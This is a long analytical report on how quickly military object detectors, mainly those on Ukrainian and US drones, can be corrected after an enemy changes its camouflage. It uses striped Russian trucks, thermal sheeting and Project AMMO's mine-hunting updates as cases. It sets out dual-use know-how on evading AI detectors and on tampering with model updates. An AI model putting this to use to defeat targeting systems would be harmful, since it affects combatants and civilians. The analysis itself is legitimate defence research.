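An attentive army could learn within a week or so that a pattern prevented nine losses in ten, but would need months to notice that it prevented three in ten. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that someone assigns the paint at random and records it for every truck, which an army under attack probably won't do. If commanders paint the trucks on the most dangerous road first, a useful pattern can look harmful. A Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana doubted the stripes but wrote that "only actual combat experience will tell for sure", though combat experience may not settle the question without such records.

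Most of the trucks lost during the trial would have been lost without it, because supplies have to move anyway. The added risk is that the stripes increase losses, for instance by making a truck easier for an operator to see.

### From one truck to a fleet

Suppose an army wants to stripe 2,000 trucks, and each one needs $60 of paint and takes two soldiers four hours to paint. (These figures are invented too.) The paint costs $120,000, which is less than four Lancets. The labour comes to 16,000 hours. A central workshop with 40 painters, each working ten hours a day, would need 40 days. If 50 units each assigned eight soldiers to paint their own 40 trucks, working the same hours, they would finish the whole fleet in four days. Mud, wear and replacement trucks would add upkeep even if the pattern never changed.

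How fast a cheap countermeasure spreads depends heavily on who can approve its use. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian volunteers, without military oversight, sent about 200 replicas of the Stugna anti-tank missile launcher to units that had asked for them. Ukrainian air defence brigades, and even single batteries, often run their own decoys. A US Patriot battery has no decoy equipment of its own. It could build a wooden radar in a day or two, but permission to use it could take much longer. Army rules allow a brigade to approve its own use of decoys, but because of how the US assigns air defence brigades, the decision in practice goes up to a division or corps commander, according to the Modern War Institute article.

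Decoys also tie up people and limit how real batteries operate, and the price of the wood includes neither. A team stays near each fake Patriot to move its radar and launchers around, and to tend the wreckage after a strike as if the battery had been real. Real batteries have to restrict their radar transmissions, partly because a silent decoy looks less plausible beside a battery that transmits regularly.

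The largest hidden cost of striping trucks may be masking their heat. Marijan pointed out that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and that paint does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. If the thermal camera does most of the detecting, the stripes offer very little protection. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, said the result would depend partly on whether Russia combined the paint with thermal camouflage.

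Hiding heat is much more awkward than painting. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes Russian infantry who carry thermal sheeting by handles to keep it away from their bodies. Each soldier hangs a radio around the neck and a torch between the legs to light the ground underfoot. Staff at a command post watch through a drone and tell them where to walk. The sheet may be cheap, but the soldier under it sees poorly and needs a drone and a controller. Covering a truck's engine would bring different problems, such as added weight and possible overheating.

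Newdick thinks such conspicuous paint is worth using only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the video. Once Ukraine has pictures of a pattern, Russia can no longer save it for a more important operation.

### Adaptation times reported from Ukraine

Estimates of how quickly each side in the war adapts range from weeks to months. Writers often say weeks, and David Axe, a journalist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), puts the cycle at "just a few weeks". The two analysts he quotes gave wider ranges. In the summer of 2025 Samuel Bendett, of the American research organisation CNA, put the cycle for drones and defences against them at between two weeks and three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said it typically took a few months but sometimes a few weeks, as with changes of radio frequency. Axe also writes that the war moves 12 times faster than an American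 development cycle of three or four years, which implies a cycle of three to four months.

Other accounts say that changing a weapon takes weeks. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* says Russia tries modifications to its Geran attack drones in combat, standardises those that work and drops the rest. Ruzic writes that the Lancet's makers respond to operators' complaints within weeks, and that Russian engineers can counter a newly observed radar emission or heat signature just as fast, but gives no data for the second claim.

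| Reported time | What changed | Kind of change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to three months | New drones and defences against drones | Mostly hardware | Bendett, in CEPA |
| A few months, sometimes a few weeks | Measures such as switching frequencies to evade jamming | Jamming and radio | Kirichenko, in CEPA |
| Weeks | Modifications to the Geran | Hardware | CSIS |
| Weeks | Lancet upgrades and responses to enemy signatures | Hardware | Ruzic |
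| About two months | Thermal cameras on Ukrainian drones, after Russian attacks in fog | Hardware, in reply to a tactic | CEPA |
| About a year, still unfinished in June 2025 | Ukraine's effort to match Russian production of fibre-optic drones | Hardware | Institute for the Study of War |
| Almost two years, still "raw" in May 2025 | One Ukrainian manufacturer's machine vision for small drones | AI | Institute for the Study of War |

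None of these figures measures camouflage against an AI detector. A radio operator who changes frequency can often tell within minutes whether the link works again, while a truck driver who uses camouflage may not learn whether it works for weeks. The only AI figure is for the time it takes to develop a capability. It predates the Hornet and gives little idea of how long it would take to correct an existing model.

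The fog case is the best documented. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began to advance under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras that most Ukrainian drones still carried. They broke through around Pokrovsk in early November. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to a significant share of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four by the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras, but 35,000 Russians were killed or wounded in December, and those losses would have slowed the advance whatever caused them. Ukraine was also able to buy existing cameras and replace the sensor rather than retrain a model.

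One unit or factory may adopt a countermeasure quickly without the rest of the army doing so. A guest commentary for RUSI in 2026 endorsed the institute's view that Russia adapts its tactics and technology quickly but changes its organisation more slowly, especially in command and control. The first photographs of striped trucks don't show what share of the fleet had stripes, and no public count gives that share.

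The evading side can also shorten its cycle by changing its countermeasure without checking whether the current one still works. If an army repaints its trucks every month, whatever its losses, its pace depends only on how fast its units can repaint. It spends a lot on paint, though, and may discard a pattern that still fools the detector.

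## Noticing the failure and collecting new training data

If Russia repaints its trucks every month, Ukraine has at most a month to correct its detectors before the pattern changes again. Part of that month passes before anyone notices that the detectors are missing trucks. People then have to collect pictures of the new look, label them and retrain the model. Update latency adds these steps to the ones that follow training:

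$$L = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{collect}} + t_{\text{label}} + t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{field}}$$

Here $t_{\text{field}}$ covers testing, approval and delivery. Some steps can overlap, as when people label the first pictures while others are still coming in, so the total time may be somewhat shorter than the sum. Engineers can shorten training by buying more computers. Noticing the failure and collecting new pictures depend much more on what the enemy does and how many people are watching the video.

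### Misses leave no record

When a detector flags a school bus as a military truck, the operator sees a box around a bus and rejects the detection. That gives the engineers a correctly labeled picture for the next round of training. When the detector misses a striped truck, no box appears and the software logs nothing, so nobody can count the misses by searching the log.

Relying only on operators' corrections can skew retraining, because they include many examples of false alarms and hardly any of misses. A model retrained on these corrections tends to flag fewer things. It may then miss more trucks than before but appear to have improved, because the log shows fewer false alarms.

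Operators need a source other than the detector to learn that it missed a truck. This could be a person watching the same video, a thermal camera, or a later event such as shelling from a battery that should have run out of ammunition. A drop in detections is a hint, but fog, a new route or a quiet week would also cause one.

Software that saves people's attention can make misses even harder to notice. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes VEZHA, the live video service in DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Its algorithms help rank drone streams by how much is happening in them, and streams over relatively empty fields get low priority. If the algorithms miss the vehicles in a stream, they may treat it as empty, and fewer people will watch it. Several operators can watch one stream and log what they see, which should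 catch some misses, but only in the streams they open.

Ukraine's AI system detects 70% of all enemy targets during video analysis, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry does not explain how it counted the other 30%. Presumably people reviewed some of the same video and marked the targets the software had missed. The 70% would then be a share of the targets that people could find, and a truck that fooled both the software and the reviewers would not count as a miss. The ministry's *What is the kill chain* applies the same figure only to military equipment, so it is unclear whether infantry are included.

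### Looking for misses on purpose

The side using the detector can have people review a random sample of stored video without seeing the detector's boxes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector normally finds 70% of the vehicles that reviewers find, but one vehicle in ten now has stripes and the detector finds only 20% of those. It would then find 65% overall. Reviewers would have to check about 700 vehicles for an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from ordinary variation.

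If they also record each vehicle's paint, a review of about 100 vehicles, ten of them striped trucks, would probably be enough to notice the failure. If the paint made no difference, the detector would find two or fewer of the ten in only about one in 600 such reviews. People therefore notice a failure much faster when they already know which change to look for. Stripes are easy to look for because photographs of them were circulating within days. A thermal cover that looks like an ordinary tarpaulin could go unnoticed for much longer.

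The side using the detector can test it on a new pattern by painting one of its own trucks in the same stripes, flying a drone around it and checking the detector's scores, since a photograph of the pattern doesn't show whether the detector fails on it. The crew knows where the truck is in every frame, so it can count the misses exactly. Staging a test could be considerably faster than waiting for enough painted trucks to appear on video.

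Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has collected training data in a similar way. Its staff drove military vehicles into realistic positions among buildings and non-threat vehicles and recorded them with ordinary and infrared cameras. Some recordings included camouflage and obscurants such as smoke, which block the view.

Engineers can also rerun the detector on stored video with a lower threshold. The striped truck in the earlier invented example scored 0.43, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag it, along with a lot of bushes and sheds. That would be too many false alerts for an operator in combat, but reviewers in an office would only need more time to discard them. The method won't find a truck that scores close to zero, and it depends on units having kept the video. A one-way attack drone destroys any video stored on board, so only the video it transmitted survives,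 and jamming may have cut that off.

### How many pictures a correction needs

Humphreys estimated that dazzle paint would require thousands of images. That seems a reasonable order of magnitude, but the number depends on what has to change inside the model.

In the invented example, the striped truck got 0.8 from its wheels and 0.9 from its outline, against a constant of −2. Suppose that retraining raises the wheel weight by half and the outline weight by a third. Each feature then contributes 1.2, $z$ rises to 0.4 and the score to 0.60, so the detector reports the truck. Because the model already measured wheels and outlines, a few dozen varied pictures might be enough to shift its weights that far. A truck under a net is harder to learn if the model has no features that respond to the parts still visible, because training then has to create them, which generally takes many more examples.

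The same shift raises the score of anything else with wheels. Before retraining, a civilian lorry that also lacks the green sides and gets 1.0 from its outline scored 0.45, and the detector ignored it. Now it scores 0.63 and the detector flags it. To prevent this, the training set also needs pictures of civilian lorries, labelled as such. Shelby Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that negative examples like these often matter as much as positive ones. Pierson used to be director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government.

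The variety of training images matters more than their number. A drone that circles a truck for half an hour at 30 frames a second records 54,000 frames, but they all show one truck in one field in much the same light. A model trained on them might learn to recognise the field instead of the truck. A few hundred pictures of 50 trucks on different roads would probably be more useful.

Engineers also have to set some trucks aside for testing, because a model can do well on its training pictures and badly on new ones. If a corrected detector finds 80% of the striped trucks in a test, the test needs about 60 separate trucks for a margin of error of ±10 percentage points. When only 40 striped trucks have appeared on video, every truck used for training makes the test less reliable. CSIS reports that Avengers, the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI team, keeps a separate set of test images. For a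 given Russian tank, the set includes images of it in other colours, in camouflage, with anti-drone nets and hidden in bushes.

Synthetic images can partly make up for missing real ones, particularly when the change is easy to imitate. Zhang and colleagues restored almost all of their radar detector's performance by training it on simulated corner reflectors, but they tested it on simulated reflectors too. Stein and colleagues had to imitate foliage and netting, and they recovered less than half of their detector's lost performance when they tested it on real photographs.

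Stripes should be among the easier countermeasures to add to the training data, since one clear photograph shows the pattern and an image editor can apply it to trucks already in the training set. A few real pictures may then be enough to check that the edited images resemble the real stripes. The effect of a thermal cover is much harder to imitate. An ordinary photograph doesn't show how warm an engine looks through the cover, so someone has to obtain a similar one, put it on a running truck and film it with a thermal camera.

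### Searching, labelling and computing

Where only real pictures will do, somebody has to find them, and the detector is a poor guide to vehicles that it misses. Suppose that a striped truck appears once in every 50 hours of video and the engineers want 200 of them. People would have to go through 10,000 hours. Fifty reviewers watching at four times normal speed would need 50 hours each, or five long days. Labelling would be much quicker. With 25 frames of each truck and 30 seconds per frame, it comes to about 42 hours of work, which ten people could finish in an afternoon. (These figures are invented too.)

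Ukraine's published figures also suggest that people can label only a tiny part of the footage its drones record. The ministry's labelled collection holds 5 million frames, equal to about 46 hours of continuous video, while its detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The labelled frames presumably come from many flights, which makes them far more useful for training than 46 hours of video from one flight.

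According to CSIS, the ministry didn't have enough staff for this work and also relied on volunteers and private companies. The Avengers team wrote common labelling rules, covering things like resolution, season and metadata, to keep the results consistent. Volunteers can draw a box around a truck after little training. But targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, to use Pierson's example. That takes more expertise, and camouflage makes it harder.

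When a labeller overlooks a truck under a net, training normally treats that part of the picture as background. If the model then correctly detects the truck, the loss goes up and the weights shift towards missing trucks under nets. The risk is greater if the old detector draws the first boxes and people only correct them, because a busy person is more likely to fix a bad box than to notice a missing one.

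Computing is usually the shortest step. Suppose engineers retrain a small detector on 10,000 pictures, going through the set 50 times, and one graphics processor handles 100 pictures a second, an assumed but plausible speed. The run takes less than an hour and a half, and ten runs with different mixtures of old and new pictures would fit into a day. Large models take longer, but CSIS found that Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can update them quickly and run them on cheap chips.

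Searching for misses can take much more computing than retraining. If each of the 100,000 monthly streams lasted ten minutes (an invented figure), checking one frame a second would mean processing 60 million frames, compared with 500,000 in the training run. AI analysis of recorded footage uses a lot of computing power, so VEZHA's team already reserves it for difficult material, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video.

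### Pictures that developers may not see

Pierson calls data constraints and classification the most persistent obstacle to the use of computer vision in American intelligence and defence. Agencies hold relevant images at different levels of secrecy and in separate compartments that require specific permission to access. Moving data between levels slows each round of work, and the restrictions routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt.

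A picture of a striped truck can be secret even when the stripes aren't, because it may reveal how much detail a satellite can see or where a drone was flying. If the engineers work on a less secret network, someone has to review each batch of pictures and clear it for transfer. Pierson adds that the problem is worst in targeting, where the labels have to keep up with new vehicle variants and camouflage. The images and labels also have to meet standards for origin and consistency that commercial developers can often ignore.

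Pierson's inside knowledge of these agencies makes this account credible, but it includes no dated case and no estimate of the delay, so classification could be adding a day to each correction or several months. The secrecy also has a purpose, because an enemy that obtained the new training pictures would learn which of its disguises the other side had noticed and could change those first.

An alternative to moving secret pictures to the developers is to let approved developers train their models where the pictures are kept.

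### The data platforms of 2026

Ukraine's largest known system of this kind grew out of an improvised one. In 2022, the volunteers who later became the Avengers team labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian equipment. According to CSIS, those models became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine. The team switched to drone footage, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes, and later focused on giving others the means to train models.

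Ukraine now has two such platforms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes Avengers Labs in its article on the 70% figure and the other platform in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Russia has a comparable service, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, published in October 2026.

| Platform | Contents | Users | Source |
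|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from DELTA | Approved Ukrainian companies and partner countries | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed-type attack drones; volume not given | More than 100 Ukrainian companies | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
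| Russian defence ministry service | Video from small attack drones, multicopters and fixed-wing drones; volume not given | More than 40 organisations | Militarnyi |

A company can sign a licence agreement to use Avengers Labs if it has no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there and no sanctions against it. CSIS explains that a drone maker can ask for footage that matches its product's camera, resolution and flight altitude, and train its model inside the platform's protected environment. This should save the company most of the collecting and labelling if the collection already includes footage of the new countermeasure.

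The Dataroom runs on software from the American company Palantir, and developers must pass a security check, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. In January 2026 it was open only to Ukrainian industry, mainly because the data were sensitive, as Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*.

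Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs, under an agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August. One of the first pilot projects in the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to protect bases, and another explores low-power AI chips. The first pilots were largely unrelated to correcting vehicle detectors. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies in September to propose uses for the platform, with an emphasis on technology that works without reliable communications or satellite navigation.

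British companies can't download the underlying data. Ukraine also removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect people who are still fighting. Livingstone does not say how long the delay is, but a British developer who relies on this source has to add it to the time needed for a correction. Other allies may face similar rules, such as Denmark, which signed a letter of intent in November, as Singsit (2026) reported in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*.

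Russia's service looks like an attempt to solve the same labelling problem. The defence ministry has written a standard classification scheme, and developers upload their results to the service, which checks that they are complete and in the right format. The ministry plans to put the trained models into combat drones. Once it does, Ukraine will need to repaint its vehicles to avoid detection, and Russian engineers will have to find the vehicles that their models miss without any alert.

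None of these accounts gives the time from new footage to a new model. The Ukrainian ministry describes the Avengers collection as "regularly updated" but doesn't say how often.

### From new footage to a new model

The best-known figures for rapid retraining come from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting objects in drone video. A team of 12 people began work in April 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* describes how intelligence analysts used the software that December on live video from small ScanEagle drones. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week, when the team had refined the algorithm six times, the figure was around 80%.

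Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd later spoke of about six updates in five days. Its wording places the updates in Africa, while Government Executive places them at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The articles may describe two deployments, or one may be slightly wrong. Either way, an update took 20 to 32 hours on average, including any data collection and labelling.

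Maven's team was adapting its software to new terrain rather than to a countermeasure. It had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video, and the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. Scrub doesn't change in response to a better model. It also presumably appeared in most of the new video, so the team didn't have to search for examples. The analysts were already watching the footage and could correct mistakes as they saw them, and the interface had a "Train AI" button. The software ran on the computers that received the video rather than on the drones, which made each update easier to install. Even under these conditions, it isn't clear how much better the software became at finding objects, because neither article explains whether the 80% figure accounts for objects it missed entirely.

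Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, and then updates the stations remotely, CSIS reports. Collecting data on a disguised truck would probably take longer, because a new drone makes noise wherever it flies and people can soon identify the source of the sound from its wreckage.

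British researchers report even faster adaptation, though not in combat. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* presents ANVIL, a system that lets soldiers develop their own detection models. Three Army units are receiving an experimental version, which Dstl says can be used to identify new targets and adapt to changing conditions within 24 hours. Dstl doesn't say when the 24 hours begin. If they begin once soldiers have usable pictures of the new target, they exclude the time needed to notice it and most of the time needed to collect the pictures. In a separate trial of mine detection, the army placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions itself, so it knew what was there and where. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* says the trial showed "rapid" retraining for new threats, but gives no time.

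## Testing, approving and delivering the new model

Soldiers who retrain a model within a day still can't use it until it runs on their drones. Someone has to check that it still does its old job, approve it, convert it for a small onboard computer and load it onto every drone that carries the old version. Together these steps make up the last term of update latency:

$$t_{\text{field}} = t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{approve}} + t_{\text{convert}} + t_{\text{deliver}}$$

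### How a correction damages older abilities

Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it detects. In the earlier invented example, engineers raised the weights for wheels and outline until a striped truck scored 0.60. Suppose the same training also halves the weight for plain green sides, because many trucks in the new pictures don't have them.

The correction that lets the detector find the striped truck also makes it miss a plain green truck in tall grass that hides its wheels. Before the correction, the visible part of the green truck's outline contributed 0.9 and its sides 1.4. With the constant of −2, $z$ was 0.3 and the score was 0.57, so the detector reported the truck. After the correction, the outline contributes 1.2 and the sides 0.7, so $z$ is −0.1 and the score is 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

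Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old pictures into the training set limits it by penalizing the model when it starts to miss the old targets. But this protects only the situations the old pictures cover. If none of them shows a truck in tall grass, the model can get worse at detecting one there without being penalized.

Engineers check for such losses with a regression test, which runs the old and new models on the same labelled pictures. They have to compare results for each type of target and condition, because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose 30 of 1,000 test vehicles are howitzers under nets. If the new model finds 12 of them where the old one found 24, but finds 20 more of the other vehicles, its total still rises by eight.

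Splitting the results into many groups also produces false warnings. With 60 groups and a 5% chance of a false warning in each, an update that did no harm would still fail three checks on average. Someone then has to look at the pictures and decide whether each failure is real. Running a test on 10,000 pictures takes under two minutes at 100 pictures a second, the speed assumed earlier for training. Test flights take much longer because they need drones, target vehicles, a range and suitable weather.

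The F-35 fighter is an extreme example of how updates that break working functions can prolong testing. Its software is mostly conventional code and far more complicated than a truck detector. *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, describes a release called 30R08. In fiscal year 2025, test teams wrote 17 deficiency reports about it, six in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing. The programme had planned three iterations of the release but needed at least 13. The two previous releases each took 13 months from first test flight to fielding, while 30R08 had taken more than 45 months and was still not in service.

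Those durations are a poor guide to a drone's detector, but the cycle of fixing one fault and causing another could easily occur there too. It may even be harder to escape, because a programmer can often fix conventional code by changing a few lines, while an engineer who finds that a detector no longer detects howitzers under nets generally has to add pictures, retrain it and repeat the whole test.

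### Civilians and friendly forces

A hurried correction, such as a lower threshold or a training set without civilian lorries, can raise false alarms without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of a road with 980 civilian vehicles a day, a narrow detector wrongly flagged about five. Suppose the correction triples the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the detector flags about 15 a day. Engineers would need to test the model on roughly 600 different civilian vehicles for an 80% chance of noticing the change. With only 100, the old model would probably produce no false alarms or one, and the new model one or two. A small test could therefore pass an update that triples the danger to civilians. Pictures of civilian traffic are at least easy to get, and engineers can reuse them for every update.

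Retraining can also make a detector mistake friendly tanks for enemy ones. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a detector may depend on paint and markings to tell the two sides apart. If engineers train it not to rely on paint because the enemy keeps repainting, it may also stop using the marks that identify its own side's vehicles. An operator can catch the mistake only if the video shows those marks clearly.

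A tired operator misjudges one vehicle, but a faulty update sent to 1,000 drones can make them misjudge the same kind of vehicle on every flight. Giving the new version to a few crews first would limit the damage, though the other crews would have to wait.

The US Air Force faces the same choice with its electronic warfare files, which help aircraft recognise enemy signals. Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a wartime process, AIR, for releasing these files faster. Specialists assess the risk and report it to commanders, who decide whether to accept it. The same approach could work for detectors. A commander might accept an incompletely tested model for flights on which an operator confirms every target, but refuse it for drones that attack without confirmation.

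### Permission to use the new model

Safety testing checks how a model handles images. Security reviewers also check who could have tampered with the model file, which networks it crosses and what it might reveal if the enemy captures it. An enemy that could slip its own version into the update system could make the detector miss its equipment without having to paint or disguise it.

Even test equipment can face long delays. In 2017 the US laboratory that prepares signal files for the F-35 bought 16 generators to imitate enemy radars more accurately. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* put the time for security certification and the related steps at about a year. That work began only in November 2017, when the programme office contracted Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, to do it. A corrected model that runs on approved computers shouldn't need the same process. But while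 a laboratory waits a year for better test equipment, it has to check every update with its existing equipment.

Classification also complicates delivery of the new model. Colonel Gary Brock, who managed electronic warfare capabilities for US Army Cyber Command, complained in 2024 of spending "an inordinate amount of time" on the systems that control movement between classification levels. He was talking about data going both from the front and back to it, so a single correction may have to pass through these systems twice. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, which quotes Brock, adds that relaxing the rules on what is secret can sometimes speed up an update considerably.

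### Onto the drone

Engineers usually train a model with weights stored as 32-bit numbers. For a small drone, they may round each weight to eight bits, which shrinks a model of 10 million weights from 40 megabytes to 10 and lets a weaker chip run it. Rounding also shifts the scores slightly, so a truck that scored 0.51 on the engineers' computer may score 0.49 on the drone. A careful team therefore repeats the regression test on the drone's hardware.

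File size also affects delivery time. Over a radio link with an assumed speed of 100 kilobits a second, the 10-megabyte version takes about 13 minutes to send and the 40-megabyte version about 53. Radio barely travels through seawater, so a submerged drone has to communicate by sound. At an assumed one kilobit a second, even the smaller file would take about 22 hours, so it makes far more sense to wait until the drone surfaces.

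One-way attack drones are hard to update because so many are already in boxes near the front. Suppose a brigade holds 600 of them, and connecting, loading and checking each one takes ten minutes. Updating them all would take 100 hours of work, or one long day for ten soldiers. If the brigade instead relies on the factory to load the new model onto new drones, and launches 20 of the old ones a day, it will keep flying the old model for another month. The stale period can therefore continue for weeks after the developers announce a fix.

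### Project AMMO

The best-documented attempt to shorten this process is Project AMMO, which updates the detectors on the US Navy's mine-hunting underwater drones. The drones scan the seabed with sonar. Sailors used to go through the recordings themselves to distinguish mines from other objects, such as fish traps. Software now does most of the sorting and sends images of possible mines to sailors for review, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report republished by gCaptain.

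The software needs frequent retraining, partly because the seabed varies. Major Nick Ksiazek led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. He told Bloomberg that finding objects on sand differs from finding them on rock or among debris. Alex Campbell, the unit's Navy lead, also mentioned "constantly changing adversary tactics".

The Navy used to tie software updates to drone maintenance, and crews had to take a drone out of the sea to give it a new model. The DIU and the Navy began looking for commercial tools in 2022, and that autumn five companies won agreements to build prototypes. Doug Beck, then the DIU's director, later said that they had chosen from 30 proposals.

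Domino Data Lab supplied the shared platform on which the teams built and retrained models. Weights & Biases makes software that tracks training runs, and Arize AI and Fiddler AI make software that monitors how models perform. Latent AI adapted the models to the drones' hardware and reports that they ran four times as fast there and used 20% less power. The detectors came from other developers, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to ExecutiveBiz's report on the DIU's June 2024 announcement.

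The new process starts with sonar data from a mission. Developers retrain a detector on the shared platform, convert it to run on the drone and send it by remote link when the drone surfaces. The Navy then monitors the detector's results and sends further corrections if it fails. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, said that an exercise in autumn 2023 had gone through the cycle from collecting sensor data to returning updated models to operators.

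That exercise produced the project's most precise figure, a 97% cut in the time needed to update the models on the drones. Verdict (2024), also citing the DIU, reports a drop from six months to "just a few days". Ksiazek told Bloomberg that deploying a model used to take six months and now took less than a week. Three per cent of six months is five or six days, so all three figures probably describe the same improvement.

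It's less clear what the six months covered. Ksiazek used the figure for deployment, while the DIU used it for updating the models. Stone (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* that teaching the drones to recognise new mines could take "up to" six months, which makes the figure a maximum rather than an average.

The companies give different figures. On the day of the DIU's announcement, Domino Data Lab (2024) gave two weeks for deployment, down from six months, and two weeks for retraining, down from 12. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives six days for each. The 18-fold cut Latent AI claims would reduce six months to about ten days. The process may have become faster, or the companies may have timed different updates. The DIU's figure is the safest to use because the unit evaluated the whole chain, though it too had an interest in showing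 that its project had worked.

None of these accounts reports how long the Navy took to notice that a detector was failing, or how many mines the detector found before and after an update. Campbell said that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions took two fewer days and ten fewer sailors. Those gains come from having a detector at all, so they don't measure the benefit of updating it in a week.

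### The Hormuz contract

The Navy has kept spending more on the project. The DIU's contracts with the five firms were worth up to $7.5 million, according to Bloomberg. In April 2025 Domino received $16.5 million to continue the work with its partners and extend it beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A year later the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million.

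That award came during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran. President Trump had said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which Stone wrote could take months. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that if the Navy had to move drones trained on Russian mines from the Baltic to Hormuz, it could be ready "in a week rather than a year". A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The contract shows that the Navy valued the faster updates enough to pay for more of them, but it isn't evidence that a retrained detector had found an Iranian mine.

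If clearing the strait takes four months, a six-month update would arrive after the crews had finished, while a one-week update would let them use the corrected model for most of the search.

Mine-hunting is also an unusually favourable case. Nobody can repaint a mine once it lies on the seabed, so a correction stays useful until the enemy lays a different type, whereas a crew can change the look of a striped truck overnight. Unlike a Hornet, the mine-hunting drones come back with their recordings, and sailors review the images before anyone acts on them.

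Lockheed Martin has described even faster sonar updates. In July 2026, during a naval exercise near Hawaii, US helicopters dropped floating listening devices that fed sound to the company's SensorMAX system. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) quotes the company's statement that operators on the ground retrained the models on new sounds "in minutes" and sent the results to the helicopter over an encrypted link. The statement calls these results "AI-enhanced undersea intelligence", which might mean a list of identified sounds rather than a new model. If the model stayed on the ground, the crew had nothing to install. Keeping it there would be a good way to shorten delivery, but only for a system with a working link.

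### Electronic warfare

Air forces had to make quick updates to their descriptions of enemy radars long before they used trained detectors. A radar warning receiver measures a signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the gaps between them, then compares these values with a library of known radars. An enemy can make the library wrong by changing its signals, much as paint can make a detector's training set unrepresentative. Counter-drone receivers that match control signals against a library have the same weakness.

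Libraries are easier to correct than trained models because adding an entry normally leaves the others unchanged, though entries with overlapping values can still cause confusion. On the F-35, the library is part of the mission data files, which help the aircraft tell friend from foe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. A wrong entry could make a friendly aircraft look hostile, so these files need careful testing too.

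During the Cold War an update could take weeks to months, because the signal had to go to a laboratory and the fix had to come back (DefenseScoop, 2024). The US Air Force later updated its F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers every quarter. In September 2023 Colonel Joshua Koslov, commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which is responsible for the update files, set a target of three hours. Within that time, a frontline unit has to send in its data, and the wing has to analyse them, work out a response and produce files in different formats for different systems (Breaking Defense, 2023).

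The wing rehearsed this in an exercise in early 2024. Aronson writes in *Rapid Raven 24-1* that the exercise began with an urgent request about a new and complex transmitter. The planners chose threats on several frequency bands so that most systems would need an update. One concern was wartime reserve modes, signal settings that a military saves for a war or emergency. The wing can't collect examples of a setting that the enemy has never used, just as Ukraine couldn't collect pictures of striped trucks before Russia painted them.

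Koslov reported good results that June, but two outlets quoted the remarks differently. Breaking Defense quoted Koslov as saying that more than half of the wing's systems were "underneath or exceeding the deadline", and calculated from this that the wing could update at least 35 of about 70 systems within three hours. *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the wording as "near or underneath the deadline". If that wording is right, some of the 35 took longer than three hours.

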